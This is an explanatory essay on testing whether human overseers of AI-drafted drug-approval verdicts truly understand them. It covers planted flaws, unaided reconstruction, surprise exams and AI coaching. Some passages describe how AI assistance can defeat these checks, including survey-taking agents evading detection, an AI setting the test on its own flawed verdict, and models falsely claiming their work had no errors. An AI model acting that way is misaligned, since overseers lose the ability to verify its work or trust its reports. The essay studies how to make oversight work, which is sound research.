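Forensic laboratories have had some success at disguising test samples. The Houston Forensic Science Center, a public laboratory in Texas, began mixing prepared samples into ordinary casework in 2015. Its quality staff know the right answers, but the analysts are meant to believe the samples come from real cases. According to a 2020 paper by the laboratory's staff, 973 samples were submitted up to 2018. Analysts completed 901 and identified 51 as tests, or about one in eighteen. To disguise the samples, the staff first had to study how evidence normally reaches each part of the laboratory. A regulator would likewise have to copy the format,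 supporting files and usual arrival time of real cases.

Disguise matters most if people work differently when they know they are being tested, and the evidence on this is mixed. In 1985 the US Centers for Disease Control reported on 13 laboratories that tested samples for drug-treatment clinics. It had disguised prepared samples as patients' own, and concluded that the laboratories took more care with samples they knew were tests. But the BMJ's 1998 experiment included a group of reviewers who didn't know they were in a study, and found no significant differences between the groups. In another trial of journal reviewers, van Rooyen, Godlee and Evans also reported no apparent Hawthorne effect, which is a change in behaviour caused by knowing that someone is watching.

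Both results can be right. The laboratories knew which samples were tests and could give them special treatment, while the reviewers knew at most that someone was studying their work. An institution could therefore tell overseers that it plants flaws, as long as they can't identify which verdicts contain them.

### Errors that get past people

Even a well-disguised planted flaw may not resemble the errors that matter. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that AI systems may make errors that people are especially likely to miss. The paper, from Britain's AI Security Institute, is about using AI agents for alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend, but much of its argument applies to any AI trained on human approval.

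Developers train many AI systems by rewarding outputs that people judge to be good. This teaches a system to avoid errors that reviewers recognise, but reviewers may reward outputs containing errors they miss, which training then fails to discourage.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an AI's drafts contain 100 errors. Fifty are obvious slips that reviewers catch 90% of the time, and fifty are subtle errors that they catch 20% of the time. Suppose also that training removes each kind of error in proportion to how often reviewers catch it.

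| | Obvious errors | Subtle errors | All errors | Share reviewers catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50 | 50 | 100 | 55% |
| After training | 5 | 40 | 45 | 28% |

Training has cut the AI's errors by more than half, and the number that overseers would miss has fallen from 45 to about 33. But most of the remaining errors are the kind that overseers are bad at finding. If a tester still plants obvious and subtle flaws in equal numbers, overseers will catch 55% of the planted flaws and about 12 of the real errors. The seeding estimate will then be about 23 errors, when there are really 45.

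Real training is less neat, and the outcome could be better or worse than this. Developers can also train an AI on answers they can check independently, such as the arithmetic in the drug trial, and the AI then loses its reward for an error even if the error fools reviewers. Bowkis and colleagues are mainly concerned with "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which have no clear standard and on which people's judgement is systematically wrong. Checking that 60 divided by 120 is 50% is not such a task, but judging whether a trial measured the kind of recovery that matters to patients might be.

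They also expect AI systems to make what they call "alien mistakes", which differ from human mistakes and may therefore surprise reviewers. For example, an AI agent might save a test for scheming (secretly pursuing a hidden goal) in a file called "scheming_test.py". The model under test could then read the name and learn what the researchers were looking for. A human researcher would be unlikely to make this mistake, so a reviewer might not think to check file names, and a human tester inventing flaws would be unlikely to think of it either.

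This argument concerns how errors are likely to develop and includes no measurement of how often reviewers miss them. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many errors in AI-generated research are still fairly easy to catch. Still, the argument gives a reason to expect real flaws to become harder to catch than planted ones if testers don't update the planted ones as the AI changes.

### Using the AI's own past mistakes

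An institution could take flaws from the AI's record instead of inventing them. It could collect verdicts later shown to be wrong, remove anything that gives the answer away, and put them into the test. The flaws would be real, and some would be strange mistakes that no human tester would have thought of.

But the collection would contain only errors that somebody noticed. Just and colleagues' bugs had the same limitation, because the researchers started with 1,179 candidate bug fixes, each for a problem a programmer had already found, and kept the 357 they could reproduce and isolate. If overseers regularly miss one kind of error, the collection will contain few examples of it, and so will a test drawn from the collection.

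In drug regulation, a collection of confirmed errors would also contain too few bad rejections. If the AI wrongly recommends approval and Paul signs, doctors may eventually notice that the drug doesn't work. But if he signs a wrong rejection, nobody takes the drug, so nobody is likely to find out that it would have helped. The collection would go out of date too, because developers can train a new version of the AI not to repeat known mistakes.

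Random audits would fill some of these gaps. The institution could pick verdicts at random, including ones that nobody has questioned, and have a separate team work out each case from the patients' files. If the AI gets 50 of 1,000 verdicts wrong, an audit of 100 should turn up about five errors, including some that overseers had approved. Such audits are expensive, and the auditors may miss the same kinds of errors as the overseers.

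Bowkis and colleagues propose two kinds of experiment that a tester could adapt. In one, non-experts judge questions that are hard for them but that experts can answer reliably. In the other, one team prompts an AI agent to hide errors in a body of research, and another team tries to find them with AI help. The second would produce flaws designed to escape notice, and the tester would know the answers because the AI had planted the errors on instruction. However, errors that an AI hides on purpose may differ from those it makes by accident.

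### What planting flaws costs

A planted flaw can do damage if nobody removes it. In a student exercise from *Fault Seeding and Mutation Adequacy* (Cameron, 2013), a team plants 100 bugs in a program, and testers find 73 of them along with 219 real bugs. The program is estimated to have had 300 real bugs, so 81 of those remain, along with 27 planted ones. A regulator that planted a bad approval and then lost track of it could put a useless drug on the market.

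The tester therefore needs a complete list of planted verdicts, hidden from the overseers, and a way to stop those verdicts after the overseer signs but before anyone acts on them. If a planted verdict replaced a real one, the sound version must still go out, and patients may wait longer for the drug. The regulator can avoid these risks by planting flaws only in old cases it has already decided, but overseers may then recognise a case or notice its date.

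Frequent tests can also teach overseers to distrust sound verdicts. If the AI gets 50 of 1,000 verdicts wrong and the tester adds 50 planted ones, the overseer sees 100 flawed verdicts in 1,050, almost twice the real rate. An overseer who expects that many errors may reject good drugs to be safe.

Some evidence suggests such a shift among journal reviewers. ASAPbio, an organisation that promotes open publishing in the life sciences, summarises a 2004 trial in which BMJ reviewers received training. Afterwards they found significantly more major errors than untrained reviewers did, but the advantage was no longer apparent after six months. Trained reviewers also recommended rejection more often. The test papers contained serious errors, so the extra rejections may have been justified, and the trial can't show whether trained reviewers would also have rejected more good papers.

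To limit this distrust, the tester can promptly tell overseers which verdicts were planted, as airport software does, and report the AI's real error rate separately. The tester should also watch whether overseers begin to reject more of the verdicts that the audits show to be sound. Even then, because a planted flaw is part of an argument the AI has already laid out, an overseer may learn to see what is wrong with such an argument without being able to construct a sound one.

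## What does rebuilding the argument unaided show?

In an unaided reconstruction, the tester takes away the AI and its text, gives the overseer the facts of the case and the approval rule, and asks for a verdict with reasons.

For the drug trial, a single sheet with the raw counts and the approval rule would be enough. Marta uses it to calculate the 5-point gain, rejects the drug and explains why the dropouts stay in the count.

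Paul may reach the same figures, because he can see from the words "everyone assigned" in the rule what to divide by. A harder sheet lists all 240 patients, one to a line, with their group, whether they finished and whether they recovered, so the overseer has to do the counting. The tester can also ask why a regulator would write the rule that way, and Paul can't read that answer off the page.

### Easier and harder versions

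A full derivation takes time, so a tester may want something cheaper. The simplest version deletes one step from a sound argument and asks the overseer to supply it:

"The rule covers everyone assigned to the drug. [Missing step.] So 60 of 120 drug patients recovered, or 50%, compared with 45% of the controls. The gain is 5 points, and the regulator should reject the drug."

The tester deleted the step stating that twenty of the 120 dropped out and none of them recovered. If the tester had deleted the controls' 45% instead, the question would have tested only whether the overseer could divide.

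Another version shuffles the steps and asks the overseer to put them in order. Programming teachers do this with lines of code and call the exercises Parsons problems. The drug verdict might make six cards:

- The rule covers everyone assigned to the drug.
- Twenty drug patients dropped out, and none of them recovered.
- The drug group's recovery rate is 60 of 120, or 50%.
- The controls' recovery rate is 54 of 120, or 45%.
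- The gain is 5 points, and the rule requires 10.
- The regulator should reject the drug.

Six cards have 720 possible orders. Eight of them make a valid argument, because the top two cards can swap places and the controls' card can go anywhere among the first four. A blind guess therefore succeeds one time in ninety. But Paul can tell from the wording which two cards go last, which leaves 24 orders, including the same eight valid ones, so his guess succeeds one time in three. Adding a true card that the argument doesn't need, such as the 60% rate among patients who finished, makes guessing harder and shows whether he knows to leave it out.

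Only the full derivation requires the overseer to decide what the steps are. It is also the hardest version to mark, because people reach right answers by routes that the tester didn't expect. *Exercise Types*, a chapter for people who teach programming, describes the same problem with automatic graders, which may reject a student's correct program because it doesn't match the teacher's. Marking only the output avoids this but doesn't show how the student worked. It would be close to useless for a verdict with two possible outcomes.

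### A minimum level of understanding

Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose that every overseer should meet a Cognitive Integrity Threshold, the least understanding of a task that a person in a given role must keep while working with AI for their oversight to be meaningful. A person below it can still approve things but can't responsibly govern them.

The threshold consists of three abilities. *Verification* is trying to prove the AI's output wrong by finding unsupported steps or contradictions that fluent wording hides. *Reconstruction* is rebuilding the reasoning, including its assumptions and trade-offs, under time pressure and without an automated summary. *Boundary awareness* is recognising when evidence is missing or too uncertain, and then stopping or passing the case on.

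Lin and colleagues claim that strength in one of these abilities can't offset failure in another, and the drug trial gives some reason to agree. Suppose nobody knows what happened to the twenty dropouts. An overseer who is excellent at rebuilding arguments might count them all as failures, get 50% against 45%, and reject the drug with a clear derivation. But the drug passes if six or more of them recovered, and if all twenty did, its rate is 80 of 120, or 66.7%. The overseer should have stopped and asked someone to trace the patients. An institution that accepts the claim would set a separate pass mark for each ability, because an average can hide a weakness. If Marta scored 9 out of 10 on verification, 9 on reconstruction and 3 on knowing when to stop, her average would still be 7.

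The claim is weaker for verification and reconstruction, which overlap. Someone who can rebuild an argument can check the AI's version by comparing the two, even if they are poor at spotting flaws as they read. Lin and colleagues also suggest adding a second reviewer when one person can't meet the threshold, so one reviewer can apparently make up for another's weakness.

They suggest checks for three fields, all without AI help:

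| Field | Unassisted checks | Signs that understanding is too low |
|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | Walk through the conditions the code must always satisfy; diagnose an inserted bug; give reasons before extending the code; trace the cause of an incident | Engineers hand debugging back to the AI, and hidden faults go unnoticed |
| Healthcare | Reason through a case without a summary; review a chart containing inserted errors; list the possible diagnoses; decide when to escalate on incomplete evidence | Clinicians defer to alerts when it is unsafe and fail to contest bad recommendations |
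| Education | Solve new problems without hints; explain the reasoning; recover from errors; check that the steps are consistent | Students can't apply what they know to new problems and depend on outside help to correct themselves |

Two of these checks are planted-flaw tests and others resemble explain-back, but all are done without AI. Lin and colleagues insist on this because they want to know whether a person can still reason when the AI is unavailable, late or in dispute, and an explanation given with the AI's help can't show that. They don't want to ban tools from daily work.

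How much an overseer must rebuild is less clear. Lin and colleagues say the threshold doesn't require "full reasoning reconstruction", but they also want regular drills without tools to test whether people can rebuild a task from first principles. These positions are compatible if a drill requires only the main structure of an argument. In their healthcare example, doctors don't have to diagnose patients without AI, but they must know the basics of listing possible diagnoses and noticing contradictions. The argument for the drug verdict is so short that its main structure is nearly the whole argument.

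Lin and colleagues expect oversight to collapse abruptly at the threshold instead of declining gradually, but *Position* is an argument and contains no measurements to show whether it does or where the threshold lies.

### How people do when the AI is gone

Experiments have measured how well people perform without AI after working with it. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, recruited 52 programmers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to write two small programs with Trio. Half, chosen at random, could use a chatbot that would produce the complete solution if asked. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

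The quiz had 14 questions, worth 27 points, on seven concepts from the two tasks. Participants had to find errors in code, say what code does, and answer questions about the ideas behind the library. Shen and Tamkin left out code writing so that minor syntax errors wouldn't affect the scores. The quiz measured unaided understanding, but it didn't test reconstruction because nobody had to rebuild a program.

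Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, reports average scores of 50% for the group with AI and 67% for the group without. The paper gives a gap of 4.15 points out of 27 (p = 0.01), which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17, but still large. The gap was widest on finding errors, the skill an overseer most needs, and narrowest on reading code. Programmers without AI ran into more errors as they worked and probably learned from having to fix them. Those with AI finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance.

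Shen and Tamkin then watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI users into six styles:

| What they did | People | Average score | Minutes taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over the writing | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Repeatedly had the AI fix or check the code | 4 | 24% | 31 |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 |
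| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Had the AI write the code, then asked follow-up questions about it | 2 | 86% | 24 |

The last style had the best score and is closest to what a conscientious overseer does with a finished verdict, but only two people used it. Participants also chose their own style, so the curious ones might have scored well with any style.

*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) reports a similar gap in what students retained. Those who had used AI scored 41% on a quiz straight afterwards, against 53% for those who had not. The gap was the same 48 hours later, so the AI users had learned less rather than forgotten faster. But the students without AI spent 11.4 minutes on one task, against 5.9 for the others, and the extra time may explain some of the difference. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) summarises a larger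 trial of about 1,000 high-school students, in which unrestricted access to GPT-4 raised mathematics practice scores by 48% but lowered scores on a later exam without it by 17%.

Experienced professionals may be affected too. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cites a study of several colonoscopy centres, where doctors working without AI found adenomas, growths that can become cancer, in 28.4% of colonoscopies before the centres introduced AI and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so some other change at the centres may explain the drop.

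A randomised experiment by Contractor and Reyes (2026), *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found the opposite. It gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Students who were allowed AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on a test without it immediately afterwards, and 3.9 points higher a week later. In the later session they also wrote somewhat better essays on a new question without any resources, though that difference could be chance (p = 0.083). Writing such an essay is closer to rebuilding an argument than answering test questions is.

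Both groups spent the same time studying, so finishing early couldn't put AI users at a disadvantage. Most AI users also asked the AI to explain things. About 9% had it do the work for them, and their first essays scored far above those of students without AI, but they had lost this advantage when they wrote alone a week later. These were probably fewer than ten students, but Contractor and Reyes also found six experiments that randomly assigned people to different ways of using the same AI tool. In four of them, steering people towards working with the AI instead of handing it the work raised their later unaided scores.

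An overseer who receives a finished verdict is much like a student whose essay the AI wrote. These results suggest that an overseer who doesn't question the text will later rebuild the argument badly. The results apply better to Paul than to Marta, though, because most of the participants were learning something new, and Marta already knew about dropouts.

Testers also need to take away the AI's work. Balepur and colleagues asked the students who had built tic-tac-toe websites to add three features to their own sites, such as a reset button, with help only from a chatbot that gave generic snippets. Students who had used the coding agent earlier did slightly better, but the agent's code had given them a head start. After the researchers accounted for how well each site had worked at the start, those students did worse. If Paul can keep the AI's table of recovery rates while he rebuilds the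 argument, his score will partly measure the table.

### Checking and redoing

International standards for financial auditing distinguish recalculation, which is checking the arithmetic in documents or records, from reperformance, which is independently carrying out a procedure or control that the client's own staff had carried out. An auditor who only recalculated would accept a verdict that divides the drug group's 60 recoveries by 100 patients, but one who recounted from the patient list would find 120. American rules for auditing a company's internal controls rank reperformance as usually giving stronger evidence than asking staff, watching them or inspecting documents.

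Reperformance is expensive, so auditors do it for only a sample of items. It also tests the client's work rather than the auditor's understanding, and an auditor with the client's written procedure can repeat it line by line without knowing what each line is for. An institution that uses reperformance to test understanding therefore has to withhold the procedure.

Mathematics teachers have worked on how to test whether someone understands an argument that they have only read. In 2012, Juan Pablo Mejia-Ramos and colleagues published a framework for writing questions about proofs that doesn't require students to find the proof themselves. Some questions concern details, such as what a term means, what role a statement plays in the proof, and what justifies a particular claim. Others ask students to summarise the main idea, divide the proof into parts, apply its method elsewhere, or work through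 it with an example.

The same kinds of question work for the drug verdict when the overseer can look at the text. A tester might ask why the twenty dropouts matter to the argument, whether the reasoning would still hold if controls had dropped out too, or how leaving out quitters could make a useless drug look effective in a trial of ten people. Several of these are explain-back or perturbation questions, so an overseer can show a good deal of understanding without rebuilding the argument.

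Mathematics also gives the best reason to think reconstruction is too strict a test. In 1993 Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem after about seven years of work. Nick Katz, one of the referees, kept asking about a step that Wiles turned out to be unable to justify. Wiles needed about a year and Richard Taylor's help to repair it. Katz caught the flaw without having found the proof himself or having to fix it. An institution that let people approve a verdict only if they could have written it would turn away some of its best checkers.

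Storey (2026), in *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt*, makes a related point about software, where no single developer has to understand a whole system if the team does. Somebody still has to confirm that the team understands it. Storey describes a student project that stalled by the eighth week of a course because nobody in the group could explain why they had made certain design decisions.

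The comparison with a referee has a limit, however. A proof is supposed to carry all its reasons on the page, so a careful reader can find a missing one. A verdict depends on facts in a file, and the AI can leave one out without leaving a visible gap. If its text on the drug trial never mentions the dropouts, an overseer could answer every question about that text correctly and still approve the drug. An overseer who starts from the list of patients finds the dropouts there. Reconstruction is therefore worth the effort mainly where the danger is that the AI has left out a fact. A quicker test for omissions would be to ask the overseer, before they see the AI's text, which facts in the file any verdict would have to address.

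### Passing without understanding the argument

Paul can pass a reconstruction test by memorising the AI's text, just as he can pass an explain-back. A tester can catch this by giving him a new trial for which the memorised answer is wrong. Suppose the new trial has 100 patients in each group. In the drug group, 20 patients drop out, 8 of whom recover, and 44 of the 80 who finish recover. In the control group, 16 drop out, none of whom recover, and 42 of the 84 who finish recover.

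| How the overseer counts | Drug group | Control group | Gain in points | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone assigned | 52 of 100 (52%) | 42 of 100 (42%) | 10 | Approve |
| Only patients who finished | 44 of 80 (55%) | 42 of 84 (50%) | 5 | Reject |
| Every dropout as a failure | 44 of 100 (44%) | 42 of 100 (42%) | 2 | Reject |

Paul gets this trial wrong if he repeats the old verdict, ignores the dropouts, or remembers only that dropouts count against a drug. Marta gets it right by doing what she did before.

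One question in a test can also reveal the answer to another. In a pilot study, Shen and Tamkin saw people scroll back and forth through the quiz and work out answers from code in other questions. They then put the questions on separate pages.

An overseer can also reach the right verdict through faulty reasoning. Paul might subtract 54 recoveries from 60, get six, and reject the drug because six is less than ten. He has confused patients with percentage points, and the tester will find out only by reading his reasons. Programmers can also finish a task without understanding the code. In *Faster but Not Wiser*, Qiao and Haque (2025) had 15 graduate students add features to unfamiliar code with and without an AI assistant, and concluded that finishing the task was not a reliable sign of understanding.

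A sound argument can also mislead the tester if it isn't the AI's. An overseer might reason that 45% of the controls recovered, so the drug needed 55%, which is 66 of its 120 patients, and it fell six short. This shows that she grasps the case, but the tester learns nothing from it about the AI's argument, which might contain the false claim that dropouts always count as failures. Whether this is a false pass depends on what she is signing. Her own argument is enough if she is signing only the rejection, but if the regulator sends the AI's reasons to the manufacturer, she has to know whether those reasons are true. The tester can find out by giving her back the AI's text once she has finished and asking where it differs from her argument.

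All of this assumes that the overseer works alone, which is hard to guarantee. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the people told not to use AI used it anyway. In the next, after clearer warnings, about 25% still did. The researchers could be sure that participants were complying only after switching to another recruitment platform and recording participants' screens.

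## Can an AI carry an overseer through the tests?

The people who broke Shen and Tamkin's rule against AI simply had the AI answer questions they were supposed to answer themselves. An AI can also coach an overseer before the test. An institution short of staff may even ask the AI that drafted a verdict to write the test of whether the overseer understands it, which can spoil the result without anyone cheating.

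| Test | The AI answers for the overseer | The AI coaches the overseer | The AI writes the test on its own verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain-back | Defeats it in writing | Defeats it unless the examiner asks unexpected follow-up questions | Rewards repeating the AI's argument, sound or not |
| Perturbation | Defeats it | Defeats it if the variants are predictable | Puts the AI's mistakes into the answer key |
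| Planted flaw | Mostly defeats it, but AI systems are weak on omissions | Helps with familiar kinds of flaw | Leaves out the flaws the AI can't see |
| Unaided reconstruction | Defeats it if the tester fails to keep the AI away | Defeats it only on a familiar case | Marks sound reasoning wrong wherever the AI erred |

### Letting the AI answer

If the explain-back is written, Paul can have an AI write it, since an AI can produce a plain explanation of dropouts like Marta's as easily as jargon like his. He can also pass a perturbation test on what the AI would say about an altered file, because he can run the AI on that file, as the tester did to get the answer key.

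Finding planted flaws is harder, but a current system might well beat Paul at it. Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71 of them at about 30 cents a paper, and the worst caught 30. The systems missed partly different errors, so together they caught 93, but running the same model three times turned up nothing new. An AI judge decided whether each comment matched a planted error, and Litvak only spot-checked its decisions.

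GPT-5.5 made 512 comments to catch those 71 errors, or about 51 on each paper. Nobody knows how many of the other comments were right, because the original papers also had flaws. If Paul copied every comment, his false alarms would probably give him away, so he would still have to pick out the comments that matter.

Survey researchers, like the tester, need to know that whoever is answering has read and understood the questions. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI agent that takes surveys while posing as an invented person. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of attention checks, questions meant to catch careless readers, and it could read a short story and answer questions about it. It also imitated ignorance, getting 95.5% of American state capitals right when posing as people with postgraduate degrees and 30%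 when posing as people who hadn't finished high school. If an AI is supplying Paul's answers, an examiner therefore can't count on them being suspiciously good.

Agents like this can be caught, though. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 detection methods on 211 people who took a survey in person and on several kinds of agent. Five methods worked well, including checking typing rhythm and hiding instructions in transparent text that only a machine would read. Together, the five flagged 2.4% of the people and every run of the agents that outside experts had built without knowing the methods. They never caught an agent whose builder knew the methods and could practise on the survey.

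That agent cost $6.23 a run, while a human participant earned $1, and it took nearly three times as long as a person. Zhang and colleagues find this reassuring because nobody could make money that way. It is less reassuring for an institution, because an overseer whose job depends on passing would willingly pay that much. Zhang and colleagues also warn that their methods may miss people who use AI to improve their own answers, as Paul probably would.

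Researchers dispute how often people cheat this way. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) describes a study funded by the survey company Prolific, which found probable AI text in fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but in around 16% of 400 responses from Amazon Mechanical Turk. Westwood objected that Prolific has a financial stake in the result and hasn't let outsiders examine its detection tool. Zhang and colleagues found that 6% to 41% of respondents failed their checks, depending on the platform, though some of those who failed may have been people who pasted text.

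Anonymous survey-takers are a poor guide to how overseers will behave, because overseers have more to lose if caught and more to gain by passing. In *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2026) consider live sessions, in which people answer a researcher aloud, the strongest check available. These sessions take staff time, as does an oral explain-back.

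### Stored answers

Coaching is harder to object to, because good coaching is teaching. If an AI explains dropouts to Paul until he can handle a trial he has never seen, he deserves to pass. The worry is that an AI might supply him with answers instead.

In principle, stored answers can pass any test of limited length. The philosopher Ned Block showed this in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) with an imaginary machine that holds typed conversations of up to an hour. The number of possible conversations is enormous but finite, because English has a finite number of words and a person can type only so many in an hour. Programmers list every conversation in which one party's replies are sensible, perhaps by writing what a particular person would say. When an examiner types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line.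 After the examiner replies, it looks for conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on.

The machine answers sensibly whatever the examiner asks, yet Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster" because its programmers did all the thinking in advance. He contrasts it with a two-way radio, which also gives sensible replies, but only because a person at the other end hears each question. Paul is like the radio when an AI whispers in his ear. After a week of drilling, he is like the machine, but with a much shorter list of prepared answers.

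The length of the list limits Paul. Suppose an examiner can choose among ten follow-ups at every turn, and each good answer depends on what came before. Five questions then make 100,000 different exams, and ten questions make 10 billion. Shieber's *Calculating the critical Turing Test length* (2014) treats this as a physical limit and calculates how long a test a memorising machine could pass given the size of its storage. Shieber (2006) argues that, under weak assumptions about what machines can exist, passing a conversational test is statistical but not logical proof of intelligence. A tester of overseers can also settle for statistical proof. No finite test rules out stored answers, but a well-made one can make it very unlikely that they were enough to pass.

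### Why short exams work on people

Teachers can learn a good deal about what students understand from an exam with only a handful of questions. According to *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025), this works because human misunderstandings of a concept are few and follow patterns, so a teacher can choose questions that expose each of them.

They call such a set of questions a keystone set. Let f\* be the correct interpretation of a concept, and let F be all the interpretations that people might hold. A set of questions S is a keystone set if it is as small as possible and

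if f is in F and f(x) = f\*(x) for every question x in S, then f = f\*

In other words, nobody who misunderstands the concept in a human way can get every question right. For the drug trial, suppose that people count patients in only three ways:

| How the overseer counts | Verdict on the original trial | Verdict if six dropouts recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone assigned (correct) | Reject | Approve |
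| Only patients who finished | Approve | Approve |
| Every dropout as a failure | Reject | Reject |

Neither question alone is enough to show whether the overseer counts correctly, but only the correct method gives "reject" to the first and "approve" to the second. The two together would therefore be enough, provided that nobody counts in a fourth way and that the answers come from the overseer's own way of counting.

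Mancoridis and colleagues argue that language models don't meet the first condition, because they can misunderstand in ways that people don't. They asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. But when a model had defined a concept correctly, it still misjudged whether an example fitted it about 28% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It also failed about 40% of the tasks that required writing or editing an example. GPT-4o, for instance, clearly explained an alternating rhyme scheme, then failed to write lines that followed it.

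These models are old by late 2026, and newer ones may do better. A critique, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, points out that students also memorise definitions to pass exams, and that no people took the same test for comparison. It also objects that the published error rates are doubled, but Mancoridis and colleagues say they doubled only the rate for judging examples.

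The point about students matters more for overseers than the condition of the models. A coached Paul can give both answers in the table while counting patients wrongly, or without counting them at all. His answers no longer come from his own interpretation, so the argument that two questions are enough doesn't apply to him. The same is true when an AI answers for him, and the AI's mistakes may be ones the examiner didn't think to look for.

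### Armstrong's surprise exam

In 2017 the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong proposed an exam designed to make drilling useless. He wanted an AI to give people real understanding, since even true statements can mislead. An AI might truthfully say that a strategy will reduce cancer, for example, without mentioning that it does so by killing everyone. His solution was to reward the AI when the person it has taught can answer questions correctly.

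The exam needs two AIs, which start with the same beliefs, and a vast pool of yes-or-no questions.

1. The pool contains only questions that the AIs' starting beliefs put close to 50–50. It also contains the negation of every question, so half of the answers are always "yes".
2. One AI, the instructor, receives new evidence and updates its beliefs. It then talks to the human and tries to convey what it now believes.
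3. The exam draws one question at random. The other AI, the interpreter, puts it into words that the human can follow. The interpreter still has only the starting beliefs, and it can't see, hear or talk with the human.
4. The human answers yes or no, and both AIs earn a reward if the answer is right.
5. The exam takes place only with a small probability after any conversation, and the instructor can't tell when it will come.

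The pool is large so that the instructor can't have the human memorise the answers. The interpreter must not know the answer, because it could hint at it in the wording. It can't talk with the human either, because it might work out what the instructor had said. The negations stop the instructor from telling the human to say "no" every time, much as the base-rate correction does for a perturbation test. Making the exam a surprise keeps it practical, because the instructor has to prepare the human every time while hardly anyone has to sit it.

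The random draw is the part an institution could most easily borrow. Suppose the pool has 1,000 questions, Paul has memorised the answers to 200, and he must get five random questions right. His chance is

(200 ÷ 1,000) × (199 ÷ 999) × (198 ÷ 998) × (197 ÷ 997) × (196 ÷ 996) ≈ 0.0003

or about 3 in 10,000. That assumes that he gets nothing right by luck, as when the examiner asks for an explanation or an exact figure. Armstrong's questions have yes-or-no answers, so Paul can guess the ones he hasn't memorised. He then has a 60% chance on each question (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) and passes about 8% of the time. Adding questions helps, but a demand for perfect answers soon starts to fail Marta, even if she is right 95% of the time:

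| Exam | Paul passes | Marta passes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 questions that he can't guess, all right | 3 in 10,000 | 77% |
| 5 yes-or-no questions, all right | 8% | 77% |
| 16 yes-or-no questions, all right | 3 in 10,000 | 44% |
| 40 yes-or-no questions, at least 34 right | 6 in 10,000 | More than 99% |

One question was enough for Armstrong because he was training an AI, whose rewards average out over many exams, but an institution has to judge Paul on his own few results. It would also need to examine him more often than the rate Armstrong suggested, about once in a thousand conversations. At that rate, an overseer with 1,000 verdicts a year has a 37% chance of not being examined that year.

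### Who chooses the questions?

Comments on Armstrong's proposal focused on the pool of questions. One commenter objected that he hadn't said how to choose them. If the pool systematically covered everything the instructor had learned, most of the questions would concern details that don't matter to people, and someone could do well without noticing the change that did matter.

Suppose ten of the 1,000 questions about the drug trial concern dropouts and the rest ask about patients' ages or the clinics' equipment. An exam of five random questions then has only about a 5% chance of mentioning dropouts. Armstrong accepted the objection and said he was thinking about it. Another commenter suggested having a third AI write questions and rewarding it when the interpreter couldn't guess the answer, the instructor got it right and the human got it wrong. The commenter noted that this could produce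 questions nobody could answer.

An institution can avoid much of the problem by sorting its questions by topic and drawing some from each, with more from the topics that decide verdicts, instead of drawing uniformly from the whole set. But someone must then judge which topics decide verdicts, and an AI's strangest mistakes may fall outside every topic on the list.

Another objection was that nothing tied the instructor's explanation to reality. Armstrong replied that neither AI chose the questions, and that both were rewarded for accurate answers, or at least for answers the instructor estimated to be accurate. But if the instructor AI's estimate is the answer key and it wrongly leaves out the dropouts, Paul passes by adopting its mistake. As in a perturbation test, the institution has to work out the right answers without the AI.

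Another commenter doubted that the exam would produce understanding, since the instructor might compress the answers into a code that a person could memorise. The reply was that the person would have to use the code in their head, and understanding helps people do that. This seems right for a vast pool of questions on a rich subject, but less so for drug verdicts, where Paul can already answer many questions with the rule "count everybody".

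Armstrong's design also has a gap for an institution that wants to test reasoning. The interpreter lacks the trial results but could know the approval rule, and it is rewarded when Paul is right. If the institution asked whether the drug would pass if six dropouts had recovered, the interpreter could tell Paul to add six to the drug group's recoveries, divide by everyone assigned and compare. Paul would then need only to remember the figures. That doesn't matter for testing whether the instructor passed on its evidence, but Marta's advantage over Paul lies in the reasoning. A person should word the institution's questions, or check an AI's wording for hints.

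### Letting the AI set the test

Suppose the AI leaves the dropouts out, recommends approving the drug on a 15-point gain, and then writes the test on its own verdict. Its explain-back checklist will include the 60% recovery rate, and its answer key for a perturbation test will divide by 100. Any flaws it plants will be elsewhere, so Marta's objection to the missing twenty patients will count as a false alarm. The AI will also mark her wrong if she rebuilds the argument correctly, while Paul can pass by agreeing with everything.

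The AI might notice its mistake while writing the questions, but there is evidence against relying on that. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) describes an experiment in which frontier models solved problems in imaginary worlds with different laws of physics and then assessed their own work. In 22 of the 30 trials that contained an error, the model claimed it had made none. The sample is small, and invented physics may be harder for a model to check than a drug trial.

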